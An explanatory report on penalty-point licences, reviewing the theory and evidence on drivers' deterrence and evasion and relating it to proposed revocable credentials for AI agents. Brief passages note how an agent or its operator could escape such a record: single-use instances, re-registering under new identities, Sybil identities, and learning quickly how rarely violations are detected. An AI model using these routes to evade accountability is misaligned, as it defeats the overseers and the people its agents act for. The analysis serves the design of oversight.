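# Revocable credentials and penalty points for autonomous AI agents

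## How a points licence is meant to work

A points licence is a permission that its holder can lose by accumulating violations. With a points-based driving licence, the authorities record penalty points, also called demerit points, for each traffic offence, and a driver who reaches a set total loses the right to drive for a time. *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* (Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet, 2012) dates the first such licences to 1947, in the United States, and *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) counted 44 countries that had adopted one. Some people now propose the same arrangement for AI agents, with the licence held by the agent or by whoever runs it.

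An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying, booking, writing code or sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a washing machine for less than 500 euros. That person is the user, on whose behalf the agent acts. The firm behind the shopping service is the operator, which deploys the agent and sets what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend without asking. Someone who runs an agent at home for private errands is both user and operator. The developer is the company that trained the agent's underlying model, and it may never learn of the purchase. The copy of the agent that handles this order is an instance, which may cease to exist after the order goes through. Before accepting the order, the shop may ask for a credential, a digitally signed statement about who the agent is, who answers for it or what it may do.

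Suppose the agent spends 700 euros, or signs her up for an insurance policy she never wanted. Under a points licence, the points go on the record of the licence holder. The holder is seldom in doubt with a car, but here it could be the instance, the operator or the developer, and the choice changes almost everything about how the licence would work.

### The parts of the system

France's system has most of the usual features of a points licence. A driver with a full licence has 12 points. An offence removes between 1 and 6, and simultaneous offences remove at most 8 in total, according to *Demerit points system* (2019), a summary by ONISR, the national road safety observatory. Service-Public's *Driving license*, a page on the French government's information site, lists drink-driving as a 6-point offence. The driver loses the points only when the offence is legally established, which generally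 happens when the driver pays the fine, and not when the police report it. A driver with no points left must hand in the licence and wait six months before retaking the test.

France deducts points from an initial credit, while most countries add them up from zero, but the arithmetic is the same. Where points accumulate, the threshold is the total at which the authority withdraws the licence. *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025) compares 28 countries and reports thresholds from 3 in Austria and Denmark to 100 in Peru. How quickly a driver reaches the threshold also depends on how many points each offence carries. In Québec the threshold is 15 and the average offence carries 2.4 points, so a driver needs about six convictions within two years to reach it. The average Québec driver had about one conviction in six years during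 the period that Dionne and his co-authors describe, so withdrawal is a remote threat for most people. Withdrawal can be temporary (suspension) or permanent (revocation). The French rule falls between the two, because the driver loses the licence permanently but may earn a new one.

Points expire in two main ways. Québec deletes points two years after the offence they were given for, while most European countries clear the whole record after a long enough period without violations. France mixes the two. A driver who has lost a single point gets it back after six months without a violation, and a driver who has lost more gets them all back after two years without one, or three for more serious offences.

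Many systems also let drivers improve their record by taking a course. French drivers can recover points this way, as Service-Public's *Recovery of driving license points* explains. Germany requires a course but leaves the points unchanged, and Luxembourg requires five days of instruction during the suspension. New drivers often get a stricter limit. In France they start with 6 points and, if they commit no offences, build up to 12 during a probation of at most three years.

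These rules count violations without adjusting for exposure, meaning how many miles a holder drives or how many tasks it performs. A courier who drives all day faces the same threshold as a pensioner who drives only to church. Some countries have more lenient rules for professional drivers, a crude correction but perhaps better than none.

### How it differs from other penalties

A fine closes the matter once the driver pays it, and how much it hurts depends on the driver's income. The Global Road Safety Facility's *Guide to the Use of Penalties to Improve Road Safety* (2023) notes that somebody who can easily afford the fine may respond better to points. Alonso and his co-authors claim more broadly that losing points has the same impact on everyone. That seems too strong, because even though everyone faces the same number of points, a courier who loses the licence stands to lose an income,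 while a pensioner stands to lose a convenience.

A points licence tolerates several violations before the holder's right to drive is affected, whereas immediate revocation needs only one offence. Most countries therefore keep some faster way of removing people who do something very dangerous. The tolerance can also help justify a strict suspension. Luxembourg grants no exceptions to a points suspension, even for people who drive for work, and *Points-based driving licence*, a page on the government portal Guichet.lu, justifies this by the chances drivers have already had to change their behaviour after earlier offences.

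A points licence also differs from a reputation score, which leaves each person who sees it to decide whether to deal with the holder. Under a points licence, one authority decides for everybody, and a driver with many points has the same rights as a driver with none until the threshold is reached. The official record can also serve as a reputation score, as in Germany, Ireland and some American states, where insurers see drivers' points when deciding whether to renew a policy.

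### Four claimed effects

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, drawing on earlier work by the economists Basili and Nicita, say that a points system is supposed to deter, select, correct and educate. Each aim depends on different conditions, and a system can achieve one while failing at another.

Deterrence means that drivers avoid offending because another offence would bring them closer to losing their licence. It depends on their believing that they are likely enough to be caught. *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, warns that the benefit will be short-lived where the chance of detection is small or shrinking. In this report, "fading of the effect" means that violations or accidents return towards their old level after a points system is introduced.

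Selection means taking the worst drivers off the road, and it does not depend on anyone responding to a threat. It works only if points are a fair guide to danger, dangerous drivers reach the threshold before they crash, and those drivers then stop driving. On the first condition, Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011) found in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* that points were a good predictor of accidents in Québec.

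Correction changes the habits of someone who already has points, through a course, a warning letter or the shock of the first penalty. It works only if the holder is able to change the habit. Education reaches people who have never had a point, who learn from the published scale which offences the authorities regard as most dangerous. What they learn is accurate only if more dangerous offences carry more points. In Italy, at the time of *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents* (Benedettini and Nicita, 2011), drivers lost 5 points for driving without a seat belt and the same number for exceeding the speed limit by 10 to 40 km/h, although speeding endangers other people far more.

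### The incentive in numbers

The usual way to formalise deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats an offence as a choice like any other, which people make if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources elsewhere. If the offence brings Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f and the probability of conviction is p, the expected utility of the offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is the utility the person gets from a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p × f, the gain less the expected penalty.

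Becker concluded that if only the product p × f matters, a government can save money by catching almost nobody and punishing those few very severely. In practice, fines can only go so high. Pinquet and his co-authors give several reasons: many offenders could not pay a very large fine, others would find ways to escape it, and the public thinks it unfair that rich and reckless drivers can pay and carry on. With a licence, the government can also punish offenders by taking it away.

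With a points licence, the penalty for an offence depends on the record so far. The expected cost of a violation becomes

p × [F + V(n) − V(n + k)]

where p is the detection probability (the chance that someone notices the violation and attributes it to the right holder), F is the fine, n is the number of points already on the record, k is the number that the offence adds, and V is what the licence is worth to its holder with a given number of points on it. A driver who gets caught pays F and goes on with a licence that is worth somewhat less, because it is closer to suspension.

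Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, built the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, a driver with an endless future chooses whether to take care. A driver who reaches the points threshold is suspended for a period, then returns with a clean record, like a beginner. Normal drivers respond to the prospect of suspension, and although reckless ones may not, suspension still keeps them off the road for a while. Pinquet and his co-authors then let drivers choose any level of care, and showed that care rises with the number of points, since a given reduction in risk is worth more to a driver who is close to suspension.

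Dionne and his co-authors count the original model among the work in which drivers take more care as their points rise, while Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, says it assumes that drivers behave the same whatever their total. The two readings may be closer than they seem, because the model has only two levels of care and a driver who is already careful cannot respond to a stronger incentive.

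An invented example illustrates the formula, using a licence with a threshold of 12 points and violations that add 3 points each. The fine is 130 dollars, which was the average in Québec. A suspension costs the driver 1,000 dollars, within the range of 700 to 1,178 that Pinquet and his co-authors estimated under one set of assumptions. The driver is considering a violation now and will commit five more before the points expire, each with a 1 in 10 chance of detection.

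The 3 new points harm the driver only if they lead to the loss of a licence the driver would otherwise have kept. A driver who already has 9 points loses the licence at once, but would have kept it without the new points only if none of the five later violations were detected. The probability of that is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, so the new points reduce the value of the licence by 590 dollars. For a driver with a clean record, the new points matter only if exactly three of the five later violations are detected. The probability of that is 0.0081, so the value falls by 8 dollars.

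| Points on the record | Fall in licence value, p = 1 in 10 | Expected cost of the violation, p = 1 in 10 | Expected cost of the violation, p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 | $14 | $0.13 |
| 3 | $73 | $20 | $0.13 |
| 6 | $328 | $46 | $0.13 |
| 9 | $590 | $72 | $1.13 |

A driver who gains 30 dollars from a violation comes out ahead on average with 0 or 3 points on the record, but not with 6. This is the intended result, since the system is meant to be lenient with occasional offenders and hard on persistent ones. If only 1 in 1,000 violations is detected, the driver comes out ahead at every level. The licence then adds practically nothing to the fine until the driver is one offence from suspension, and even there the expected cost is about a dollar. Raising the expected cost back to 72 dollars through severity alone would require a suspension that cost the driver about 72,000 dollars.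 Becker's approach of making punishment more severe when it is less certain fails here, because a suspension can't cost a driver more than the licence is worth.

The example leaves out discounting and assumes that the driver does not become more careful as the points mount. It also treats all points as expiring together, but the expiry rule affects how care changes over time. Dionne and his colleagues predict that under the Québec rule, care jumps after each violation and then declines as the old offences approach deletion. Under the European rule, care should grow during a clean period, because a new offence would restart the clock and the driver would lose all the time already waited. It should then fall sharply on the day the record becomes clean.

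Benedettini and Nicita also point out that drivers can choose which violations to risk their points on. An Italian driver who started wearing a seat belt avoided losing 5 points and could risk them on speeding instead. So a licence holder can respond rationally to a points system by giving up the violations that bring little benefit and continuing the ones that bring more.

### What the model assumes about the holder

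The model applies only if the holder persists. A holder that won't be around to use the licence later has no V to lose and faces only the fine. An instance that exists for a single purchase is in this position, though its operator is not. Whoever makes today's choice must also know how many points are on the record. People forget, which is presumably one reason Québec's public insurer warns drivers who pass seven points. Finally, the holder must value the licence, which it will not do if it can carry on just as well without one. Human drivers mostly meet these conditions, but whether AI agents do has to be tested by experiment.

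Finally, the authority must be able to keep identifying the holder over time. In Bourgeon and Picard's model, a driver gets a clean record only by serving a suspension. Economists use the term whitewashing for dropping a bad record by re-registering under a new identity. If re-registering is free and instant, V(n) is the same for every n and the formula reduces to p × F, an ordinary fine. Sybil identities, which look independent although one party controls them all, have a similar effect. A party that spreads 12 points evenly over four of them has 3 points on each and keeps every licence.

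## Drivers' penalty points: how much behaviour changed and for how long

Most studies find that accidents fall after a country introduces penalty points for drivers. It is less clear how long the fall lasts. The usual estimate, less than eighteen months, comes from one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), and the evidence for it is weaker than its wide repetition suggests.

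### Two meta-analyses

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño found almost fifty studies of points systems and kept 26 of them, from 11 countries. They excluded purely theoretical work and studies that compared accidents before and after without trying to separate the effect of the points from other changes. The remaining studies provided 50 estimates of the effect's size and 20 of how many months it lasted. They averaged these, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

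Alonso and his co-authors searched three databases in September 2023 and also found 26 papers. Many of these don't measure the size of the effect, because they are opinion surveys, legal analyses or, in Bourgeon and Picard's case, a mathematical model. Alonso's team could pool only 10 papers, and 8 of those came out in 2011 or earlier. Seven had already been in the first meta-analysis, so the second is hardly an independent check on it.

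| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Estimates | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Accidents, deaths and injuries | 24 | 15.8% |
| 2012 | Violations and risky driving | 18 | 27.4% |
| 2012 | Emergency visits, operations and hospital stays | 8 | 52.0% |
| 2025 | All outcomes together | 25 | 21.7% |
| 2025 | Deaths | 9 | 10.4% |
| 2025 | Non-fatal injuries | 7 | 9.1% |

The first meta-analysis's result is usually summarised as "15 to 20%". The average is about 16% assuming the true effect can differ between countries, and 19% assuming it is the same everywhere. The effect evidently does differ, since almost all the variation in the results came from differences between the studies rather than chance.

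There are signs that 16% is too high. Two statistical tests found no publication bias, but a plot of the estimates was lopsided, as it would be if studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. The 16% also seems to come from averaging the logarithms of the percentage reductions, which would leave out any study that found no reduction, because zero has no logarithm.

The 21.7% in the second meta-analysis is harder to interpret, because it mixes deaths and accidents with speeding, traffic tickets and failure to wear a seat belt. The meta-analysis weights estimates by sample size, so a single Brazilian study carries 47% of the weight. That study, by De Figueiredo and colleagues, compared figures before and after a new traffic code that also raised fines. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño had named it as an example of a simple before-and-after comparison and left it out of their analysis.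 Another of the pooled papers reports that road deaths in Spain fell by 62% between 2005 and 2014, but Alonso and his co-authors note that it did not analyse other possible causes.

The Aleatica Foundation in Mexico paid for the 2025 study, and one of the four authors works there. All four declare no conflict of interest. The funding alone would be a weak reason to doubt the result, but the way the study pooled earlier papers gives stronger ones. The figures for deaths and injuries look more useful than the overall figure, though they rest on the same small group of mostly old papers.

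### How long the effect lasted

The 2025 meta-analysis does not test how long the effect lasts. It refers to "a sustained reduction in accident rates over time" immediately after citing the earlier meta-analysis, which found the opposite. It later mentions that accidents in Spain began to rise again in 2013, seven years after the points system started, and that some of the studies it reviewed found that the effect weakened.

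The claim that the effects fade depends on the 20 effect durations that Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño collected. The average was 16 or 17 months, depending on the method. They report that no effect lasted more than two years, and that seven of the nine that lasted more than one year were in Spain or Italy. In the Czech Republic, deaths were about 30% lower for the first three months, but the improvement then disappeared.

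However, a study can't detect an effect beyond the end of its data, and several of the durations look like the length of the follow-up. Two Spanish studies appear with a duration of 18 months, but their data ended in 2007, 18 months after the system began. An Italian study of seat belts appears with 15 months because the researchers made their last observations then, when belt use was still high. According to the authors' own table, the effect in a third Spanish study, with data up to 2009, lasted throughout the study period. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that no effect lasted more than two years.

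The average also includes a two-month figure from Ontario that isn't comparable, because it measures how long individual drivers were safer after a conviction. The true average is therefore probably longer than 16 months, but nobody can say by how much. Besides the Czech case, the benefit did fade gradually in the Italian region of Lazio, and a fall in spinal injuries in Ireland did not last.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

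Pinquet and colleagues report that Québec's rate of road deaths fell by half in the fifteen years after it introduced penalty points in 1978. They also note that Québec introduced no-fault insurance for injuries at the same time, and that death rates had been falling across the developed world since the 1970s. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall was due to the points.

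Governments also tend to publicise points systems heavily before introducing them. Spain campaigned for six months before its system started on 1 July 2006, and sent a letter to each of the country's roughly 14 million drivers. In Denmark, average speeds began to fall two or three months before the system came into force. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) attributes this to effective campaigning and says speeds stayed about 3% lower for six months. If drivers are responding partly to the campaign, some of the apparent decline in a points system's effect may be the campaign's effect wearing off. But if drivers slow down before the start date, comparing the weeks on either side of it will understate the system's effect.

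Policing affects both how people drive and how many violations are recorded. Convictions in Québec stayed fairly level during the 1980s and 1990s while accidents fell. Pinquet and colleagues suspect that drivers were committing fewer violations but that radars and other devices caught a larger share of them. Anyone who looked only at convictions would have concluded that drivers had not improved.

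### Comparing the days around the start

Cars and roads become safer gradually, so they can hardly explain a sudden drop in accidents when a points system begins. A regression discontinuity design therefore compares accidents just before and just after the start date. De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone (2013), in *The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences*, applied this method to Italy, where points began in July 2003. They found about 9% fewer accidents and 30% fewer deaths, after allowing for police patrols, speed cameras, weather, petrol prices and unemployment.

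Seat belts probably explain much of the gap between those two figures, since a belt doesn't prevent a crash but may save the person wearing it. In Italy, offences with a 5-point penalty, such as riding without a helmet or driving without a belt, fell sharply, while those with a penalty of 10 points, such as drink-driving and serious speeding, did not show the same drop. This fits Benedettini and Nicita's argument that drivers save their points for the violations they value most. The increase in belt use also seems to have lasted. In the Veneto region, belt use among drivers rose from 54% to 83% within three months and had not fallen back a year later.

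Spain provides the strongest evidence against fading. *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety* (Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas, 2021) reports that offending drivers, accidents and deaths each fell by 14%, and injuries by 16%. The data in an earlier version, *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety: An Empirical Approach* (2018), come from crashes on roads outside towns, so an offender here is a driver who broke a rule in a crash. This count depends less on the number of patrols than a count of convictions would, but the data do not track individual drivers over time.

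The earlier version gives two further reasons to believe that the points themselves mattered. The most serious offences fell by about 30% and the mildest by 12%, as expected if drivers were responding to the size of the penalty. Incidents that carried no points, such as those involving pedestrians' violations, drowsy drivers or sudden breakdowns, did not fall. The effect showed no sign of fading two years after the start, and in the 2021 version the deterrent effect grew over time.

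With this design, the same pattern could also come from a campaign that told drivers which offences carried points, or from police concentrating on those offences. Enforcement may also explain why the effect lasted. *From legislation to compliance*, a 2019 study by Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and colleagues, looked at road deaths in Spain from 2005 to 2015. It found that the points licence and a tougher penal code had both reduced deaths, for different lengths of time, and that speed cameras and other monitoring reinforced both measures.

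A recent study of Thailand, which introduced points in January 2023, is much less informative. *Can Non-Monetary Sanctions Improve Road Safety?* (Tunsuparp, 2025) examined daily accidents in Bangkok during the year before and the year after. Accidents did not drop when the system began, and the average rose from 4.7 a day in 2022 to 7.3 in 2023. But the daily figure then grew more slowly, by about 0.003 accidents each day instead of 0.008. For all vehicles together, this change is significant only at the 10% level. Because the system covered the whole country, there was no unaffected place to compare Bangkok with, and growth could have slowed for other reasons, such as traffic settling down after the pandemic.

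### Do drivers become more careful as points mount?

National totals don't show whether the drivers who have points are the ones who change, so researchers have to follow individuals. Even then, the data show only the net result of two opposing effects. Drivers with many points are on average worse drivers, so they are more likely to offend again, but the threat of losing their licence makes them less likely to.

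Pinquet and colleagues detected the effect of the threat of losing a licence. They drew a random sample of 40,000 licence holders in Québec in 1983, added about 300 young drivers a year, and followed them until 1996. Drivers with more points tend to be worse drivers, so if the threat had no effect, the risk of a new conviction should only rise with the number of points. In the years before 1992, the risk rose up to seven points, where drivers were 2.65 times as likely to get another conviction as drivers with a clean record, and then fell. A driver who went from seven points to nine became 19% less likely to be convicted again. The threat itself must have reduced the risk by more than 19%, because it also had to offset the higher risk expected of a driver with another violation.

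Only 1.4% of drivers were in that range, though. The public insurer's warning at seven points may also have done some of the work.

The evidence is weaker for accidents, because accident risk kept rising up to ten points. The paper suggests two explanations. The data didn't separate accidents the driver caused from those somebody else caused, and drivers close to suspension may have watched for radars without otherwise driving better. If the second explanation is right, a points licence could reduce recorded violations without making the roads much safer.

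In 1992 Québec also began charging higher insurance premiums to drivers with more points. Convictions fell by about 15%, even though the change increased the financial incentive by an average of only about $12 per violation, on top of an average fine of $130. The study, which had no comparison group, suggests that drivers may have overestimated how likely another offence was to raise their premium.

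Danish drivers reacted earlier. Abay (2018), in *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?*, found that drivers with at least one point reduced their offences by 9 to 34%, with larger reductions among drivers with more points. The results may differ from Québec's because Denmark's threshold is only three points, so one point brings a driver a third of the way to losing the licence, compared with about a sixth for an average offence in Québec. However, the studies also use different methods.

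Abay and Kahsay (2018), in *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies*, found that the Danish effect faded after the first two years of the reform, while a stricter penalty, the conditional suspension of the licence, had a lasting effect. They also found that drivers mainly cut back on the type of offence that had earned them the penalty. A driver with a point for speeding became less likely to speed, but not necessarily a better driver in general.

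Norway disqualifies drivers for six months if they collect eight points within three years. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations*, a study of the Norwegian register, aimed to test whether drivers' points in one period predicted new points in the next. TØI, the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, concludes from its own analyses of the register that drivers close to losing their licence reduce their risk of further violations. Since 2011, drivers in their first two years have received twice as many points for each violation, and their crash risk has fallen more than other drivers'. TØI calls the new rule only a possible explanation. In its questionnaire, drivers with many points reported the greatest improvement in their driving, but self-reports from people close to losing their licence may be unreliable.

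The best-known study of drivers' behaviour immediately after a penalty comes from Ontario. Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003) used a case-crossover design, which compares each driver with themselves at different times, so lasting differences between good and bad drivers don't affect the result. In the month after a conviction, a driver's risk of a fatal crash was about 35% lower. The benefit had shrunk by the second month and was no longer statistically significant after the third. Points stay on the record far longer, so drivers who were tracking how close they were to suspension should have remained careful. The shock of being caught is therefore perhaps a better explanation than the threat of suspension. Some drivers may also have driven less for a while.

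It is harder to establish whether drivers relax once their points expire. Theory predicts that they become less careful as an old violation nears deletion. In Québec, the risk of a new conviction fell as time passed since the last one. This doesn't refute the theory, because people who go a long time without a conviction tend to be better drivers.

In *Warning, Learning and Specific Deterrence*, Benedettini and Nicita followed 50,000 Italian drivers from July 2003 to May 2009 and found that the points system deterred repeat offenders at first, but that the effect vanished over time. It weakened more among drivers who had regained points after a period with a clean record. This would be expected if drivers relaxed after regaining their points, but some of it may be a statistical artefact. Drivers regain points by going without a recorded violation, which takes some luck as well as care, and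 people who have been unusually lucky will on average do worse afterwards.

### Why the effect fades

Drivers do not know how likely they are to be caught. When a points system starts, they have heard months of warnings and may expect to be caught quite often, but they then begin to learn from experience. Suppose a driver initially expects the police to notice one violation in ten, and gives this belief as much weight as ten past violations. After 40 more violations without a penalty, the estimate falls to one in fifty. The expected penalty for a violation falls with it, even though the rules haven't changed. Someone who commits one violation a week would take about nine months to learn this, while an operator with thousands of AI agents could learn it in a day.

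Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, citing earlier work on the Czech Republic, suggest that police may also reduce enforcement because they trust the points to deter drivers by themselves. SWOV considers low or decreasing enforcement the probable reason the effect fades, and elsewhere suggests that countries cannot permanently maintain the enforcement a points system needs.

These explanations are plausible, but few studies have measured enforcement and the fading effect together, so the evidence is indirect. In Al Ain, in the United Arab Emirates, points had no significant effect on speeding, which the researcher blamed on a lack of effective monitoring. In Spain, where cameras reinforced the system, the effect lasted longer than in most places. In *The EU BestPoint project*, Klipp, Machata and van Schagen recommend that drivers face a high chance of losing their licence and be aware of it.

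Italy later passed a law that imposes heavy penalties in the rare cases where a driver kills or injures somebody. In *Points or Prison?*, Tonin (2021) compared the two reforms and found that deaths and injuries fell more under the points system, where penalties were mild but easy to incur. The comparison is rough, because the reforms came more than a decade apart and roads were presumably safer by the time of the second. Even so, the result is consistent with the view that frequent small penalties deter people better than rare severe ones.

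The right response depends on why the effect faded. If enforcement has declined, a government can restore it. But if drivers have learned that detection was never likely, another campaign will at best make them overestimate the risk of being caught for a few more months.

### How well points predict crashes

After the deterrent effect has faded, a points system can still take dangerous drivers off the road, provided that points predict who will crash. They do in Québec and elsewhere. A study in Victoria, Australia, found that drivers' past offences improved predictions of who would have an accident. In California, Gebers and Peck used traffic convictions to identify drivers who would later crash and reported a 14.9% improvement in accuracy.

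Chipman (1975), in *The stability of accident and collision rates among drivers*, found that drivers with many points kept collecting points and convictions at a fairly stable rate. But records from three or more years earlier were not much help in identifying drivers currently at high risk of an accident.

Even if points predict accidents well, they are of limited use for choosing whom to suspend, because accidents are rare. About 6.7% of Québec drivers had a police-reported accident each year. If drivers with more than seven points had three times that risk, a generous assumption, about 20% of them would have an accident in a given year, so suspensions would hit four people who were not going to have one for every person who was. These drivers made up only 1.4% of the total, so removing them all would prevent about 4% of accidents. Removing high-risk drivers therefore can't by itself account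 for falls of 14 or 16%. The Spanish researchers also rule out suspensions as the cause of their results, which leaves deterrence as the main explanation.

### How long a record should last

The designers of a points system have to decide when points expire. Québec keeps points for two years, while Thailand restores them one year after the violation. A simple calculation shows that this difference matters a great deal. The table gives the chance that a driver is over the limit at any one moment in a system that suspends drivers when they have six convictions on record, as Québec's does on average. The calculation assumes that each driver's convictions arrive at random at a steady rate, and it ignores time spent suspended.

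| Convictions per year | Record lasts 1 year | Record lasts 2 years | Record lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (Québec average) | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.7% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 21% | 93% |

A driver with two convictions a year has about twelve times the average conviction rate. With a one-year record, that driver would almost never reach the limit and the threat would be empty, while with a five-year record they would be over it nearly all the time. A lower limit or more points for serious offences can make up for a short record. In Québec, according to the public insurer, SAAQ, excessive speeding can bring more than 30 points for one conviction, twice the limit for an adult over 25, so the worst offenders don't benefit much from the two-year rule.

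If convictions stayed on record permanently, an average Québec driver would reach six after about 35 years, so the system would end up suspending people for having driven a long time. A careful year would keep a driver's total from rising but could never lower it. Drivers one offence from the limit would still have a strong reason to behave if they thought they could avoid that offence for the rest of their lives, but little reason if they expected to lose their licence eventually.

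The same trade-off exists wherever people rely on past records, such as when lenders look at old defaults or buyers look at old complaints. In *Memory and Markets*, the economists Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo study markets in which the quality of sellers changes over time. A seller with an old bad record may have improved since, but can't show it if nobody will buy from them. This argument for deleting old records is stronger when people change faster. Chipman's finding suggests that deleting drivers' points after about three years loses little useful information about accident risk.

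A driver's record can also be restored all at once or gradually. In Spain, as Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues describe, a driver gets the full balance back after two years without an offence, or three after a very serious one, and can then be expected to become much less careful. New South Wales, in Australia, removes one point after a year without an offence. A driver with several points then has a reason to stay careful after the first is removed, because the next removal is a year away. The drawback is that a driver who really has improved keeps the old record for longer.

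## How drivers and vehicle owners avoid their points

A driver who wants to keep a licence can either drive better or keep points off the record. Both reduce recorded points, so a fall in recorded violations may overstate how much driving has improved.

### Points on someone else's licence

A police officer who stops a car can see who is driving, but a speed camera photographs the number plate, which identifies the vehicle's keeper and not the driver. The points go on the driver's licence, so, as Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño explain, the authorities can't simply assign them to the owner through the registration number. They usually have to ask the keeper who drove, and if someone else claims to have been driving, that person gets the points.

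According to Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, the people who sell this service mostly drive little or haven't driven for years. The invented example from the first section shows why they can charge little. Three more points cost a driver who already has nine about 590 dollars in licence value, but cost a driver with a clean record only 8 dollars. Any price between those amounts leaves both drivers better off, and someone who has given up driving loses nothing by taking the points. Because the penalty is meant to weigh more heavily on persistent offenders, they are also willing to pay the most for a stand-in.

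Until the summer of 2026, people in Germany could legally have their points entered on another person's record. Richard Damm, who heads the federal agency that keeps the points register, told parliament that no law prohibited this or finding someone willing to take the points (Damm, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*).

Nobody seems to know how common the practice is. At a hearing in the Bundestag (2026), Damm had no figures, but said the agency had noticed a small number of people with so many points that one had to ask whether they had committed all the offences. Marco Schäler of the police union DPolG had the subjective impression that paid trading was the smaller part of the problem. He said drivers who can't risk more points turn first to relatives and friends, preferably of about the same age, and only rarely to a paid service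 on the internet.

The government's original bill would have fined only people who traded points commercially. GdP (2026), the position paper of Germany's largest police union, objected that this would miss most of those involved. A speeding driver who pays a stand-in to take the points isn't running a business, and the stand-in usually does so only once, because the points add up. The transport committee agreed to cover private arrangements too. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses (15. Ausschuss)* (2026), explains that families and acquaintances account for a considerable share of the cases in which someone is falsely named as the driver.

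The ban took effect on 1 July 2026, with a maximum fine of 30,000 euros. It covers anyone who tries to deceive an authority about who committed an offence that carries points, offers to do so, or puts people in touch for that purpose (Burhoff, 2026, *BVerfG II*). In September the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that the law treats a favour within the family like a commercial service. The court found the complaint inadequately argued, so it has not decided whether the law is constitutional.

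The same reform gave the authorities six months instead of three to pursue a traffic offence (Pappelbaum, 2026, *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*). This should help against false names, because pursuing the wrong person uses up time the authority needs to find the right one.

It is too early to say whether the ban works, but there are reasons to doubt it. GdP expects the offers to move to websites hosted abroad, where German investigators have almost no powers. Private arrangements may be no easier to detect. Schäler told the hearing that local offices already compare the camera's picture with the photograph on the keeper's identity card, so they have grounds for suspicion when somebody else confesses. Thomas Kiel d'Aragon, who represented the municipalities, replied that offices typically can't compare the picture with a photograph of the person who confesses,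 and would notice only an obvious mismatch. If they detect one false confession in a thousand, the expected fine for each is at most 30 euros.

British and Australian courts can send people to prison for lying about who was driving. In 2003 a camera caught the car of Chris Huhne, who later became a British cabinet minister, and his wife, Vicky Pryce, accepted the points. The story came out in 2011, after the marriage had ended and Pryce had spoken to journalists. Two years later a court sentenced each of them to eight months in prison. Marcus Einfeld, a retired Australian judge, avoided a 77-dollar speeding fine in 2006 by naming a friend as the driver. A newspaper discovered that the friend had died three years earlier, and Einfeld went to prison in 2009. In both cases the authorities had accepted the lie before the press exposed it. In 2022 China introduced national rules that instead fine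 buyers, sellers and brokers of points in proportion to the money that changed hands.

### Vehicles whose driver nobody names

When a vehicle belongs to a company, the company may not need a stand-in to take the points. It has no driving licence, so if it pays the fine for the driver and doesn't say who was driving, nobody gets the points.

Several countries therefore require keepers to name the driver. In Britain a private keeper who fails to do so can get six points, twice as many as for ordinary speeding, which removes the advantage of staying silent. But if the keeper is a company, a court can only fine it, because it has no licence to put the points on. Since 2017 France has required companies to name the driver, with a separate fine for those that don't. Before then a manager could pay the speeding fine and the employee would keep all 12 points.

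Italy tried taking the points from the vehicle's owner if nobody named the driver. The Constitutional Court struck this rule down in 2005, ruling that losing points is a personal penalty and can't be imposed on someone merely for owning the car. Owners who don't name the driver now pay an additional fine instead. A wealthy owner or a company with urgent deliveries may prefer to pay this fine, which lets them legally avoid the points that other drivers pay a stand-in to take.

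German authorities can instead order a keeper to maintain a logbook of who drives the vehicle. The order can't recover points that have already gone unrecorded, but the logbook may identify the driver next time if the entries are honest.

A fleet owner who does name drivers may still choose which ones to name. If four employees share a van and each can take three more offences without losing their licence, the company can commit twelve before anybody loses one. This has the same effect as using Sybil identities, except that the four drivers are real people. An employee who takes points for a colleague runs a risk, so this presumably works better in a family business than in a large company with a works council.

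Foreign drivers can escape points because the country where they offend didn't issue their licence. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño report that some countries exempted them entirely. Luxembourg instead gives non-resident drivers a "virtual" licence on which it can record points. Singapore bans foreign licence holders from driving there once they accumulate 24 points within 24 months. Both countries can open a record without the home country's cooperation, but they have to find the driver again to enforce a ban.

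### Driving on and driving away

Suspension is meant to stop dangerous people from driving, but it only takes away their permission. Someone who keeps driving without a licence avoids most of the effect of suspension and has no more points to lose. A camera won't detect this, since the number plate is still valid. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, citing a British report, name unlicensed driving as a possible side effect of points systems, but don't estimate how much of it those systems cause. Many unlicensed drivers lost their licence for other reasons or never had one.

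The most promising countermeasure is to take away the driver's car as well as the licence. Since 1995, California has impounded the vehicles of suspended and unlicensed drivers for 30 days. David DeYoung, a researcher at the state's motor vehicle department, compared drivers who lost their cars with similar drivers from the year before the law took effect. Over the following year, first-time offenders who lost their cars had about a quarter fewer crashes, and repeat offenders had over a third fewer. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the result makes sense because losing a car is much harder to ignore than losing a licence.

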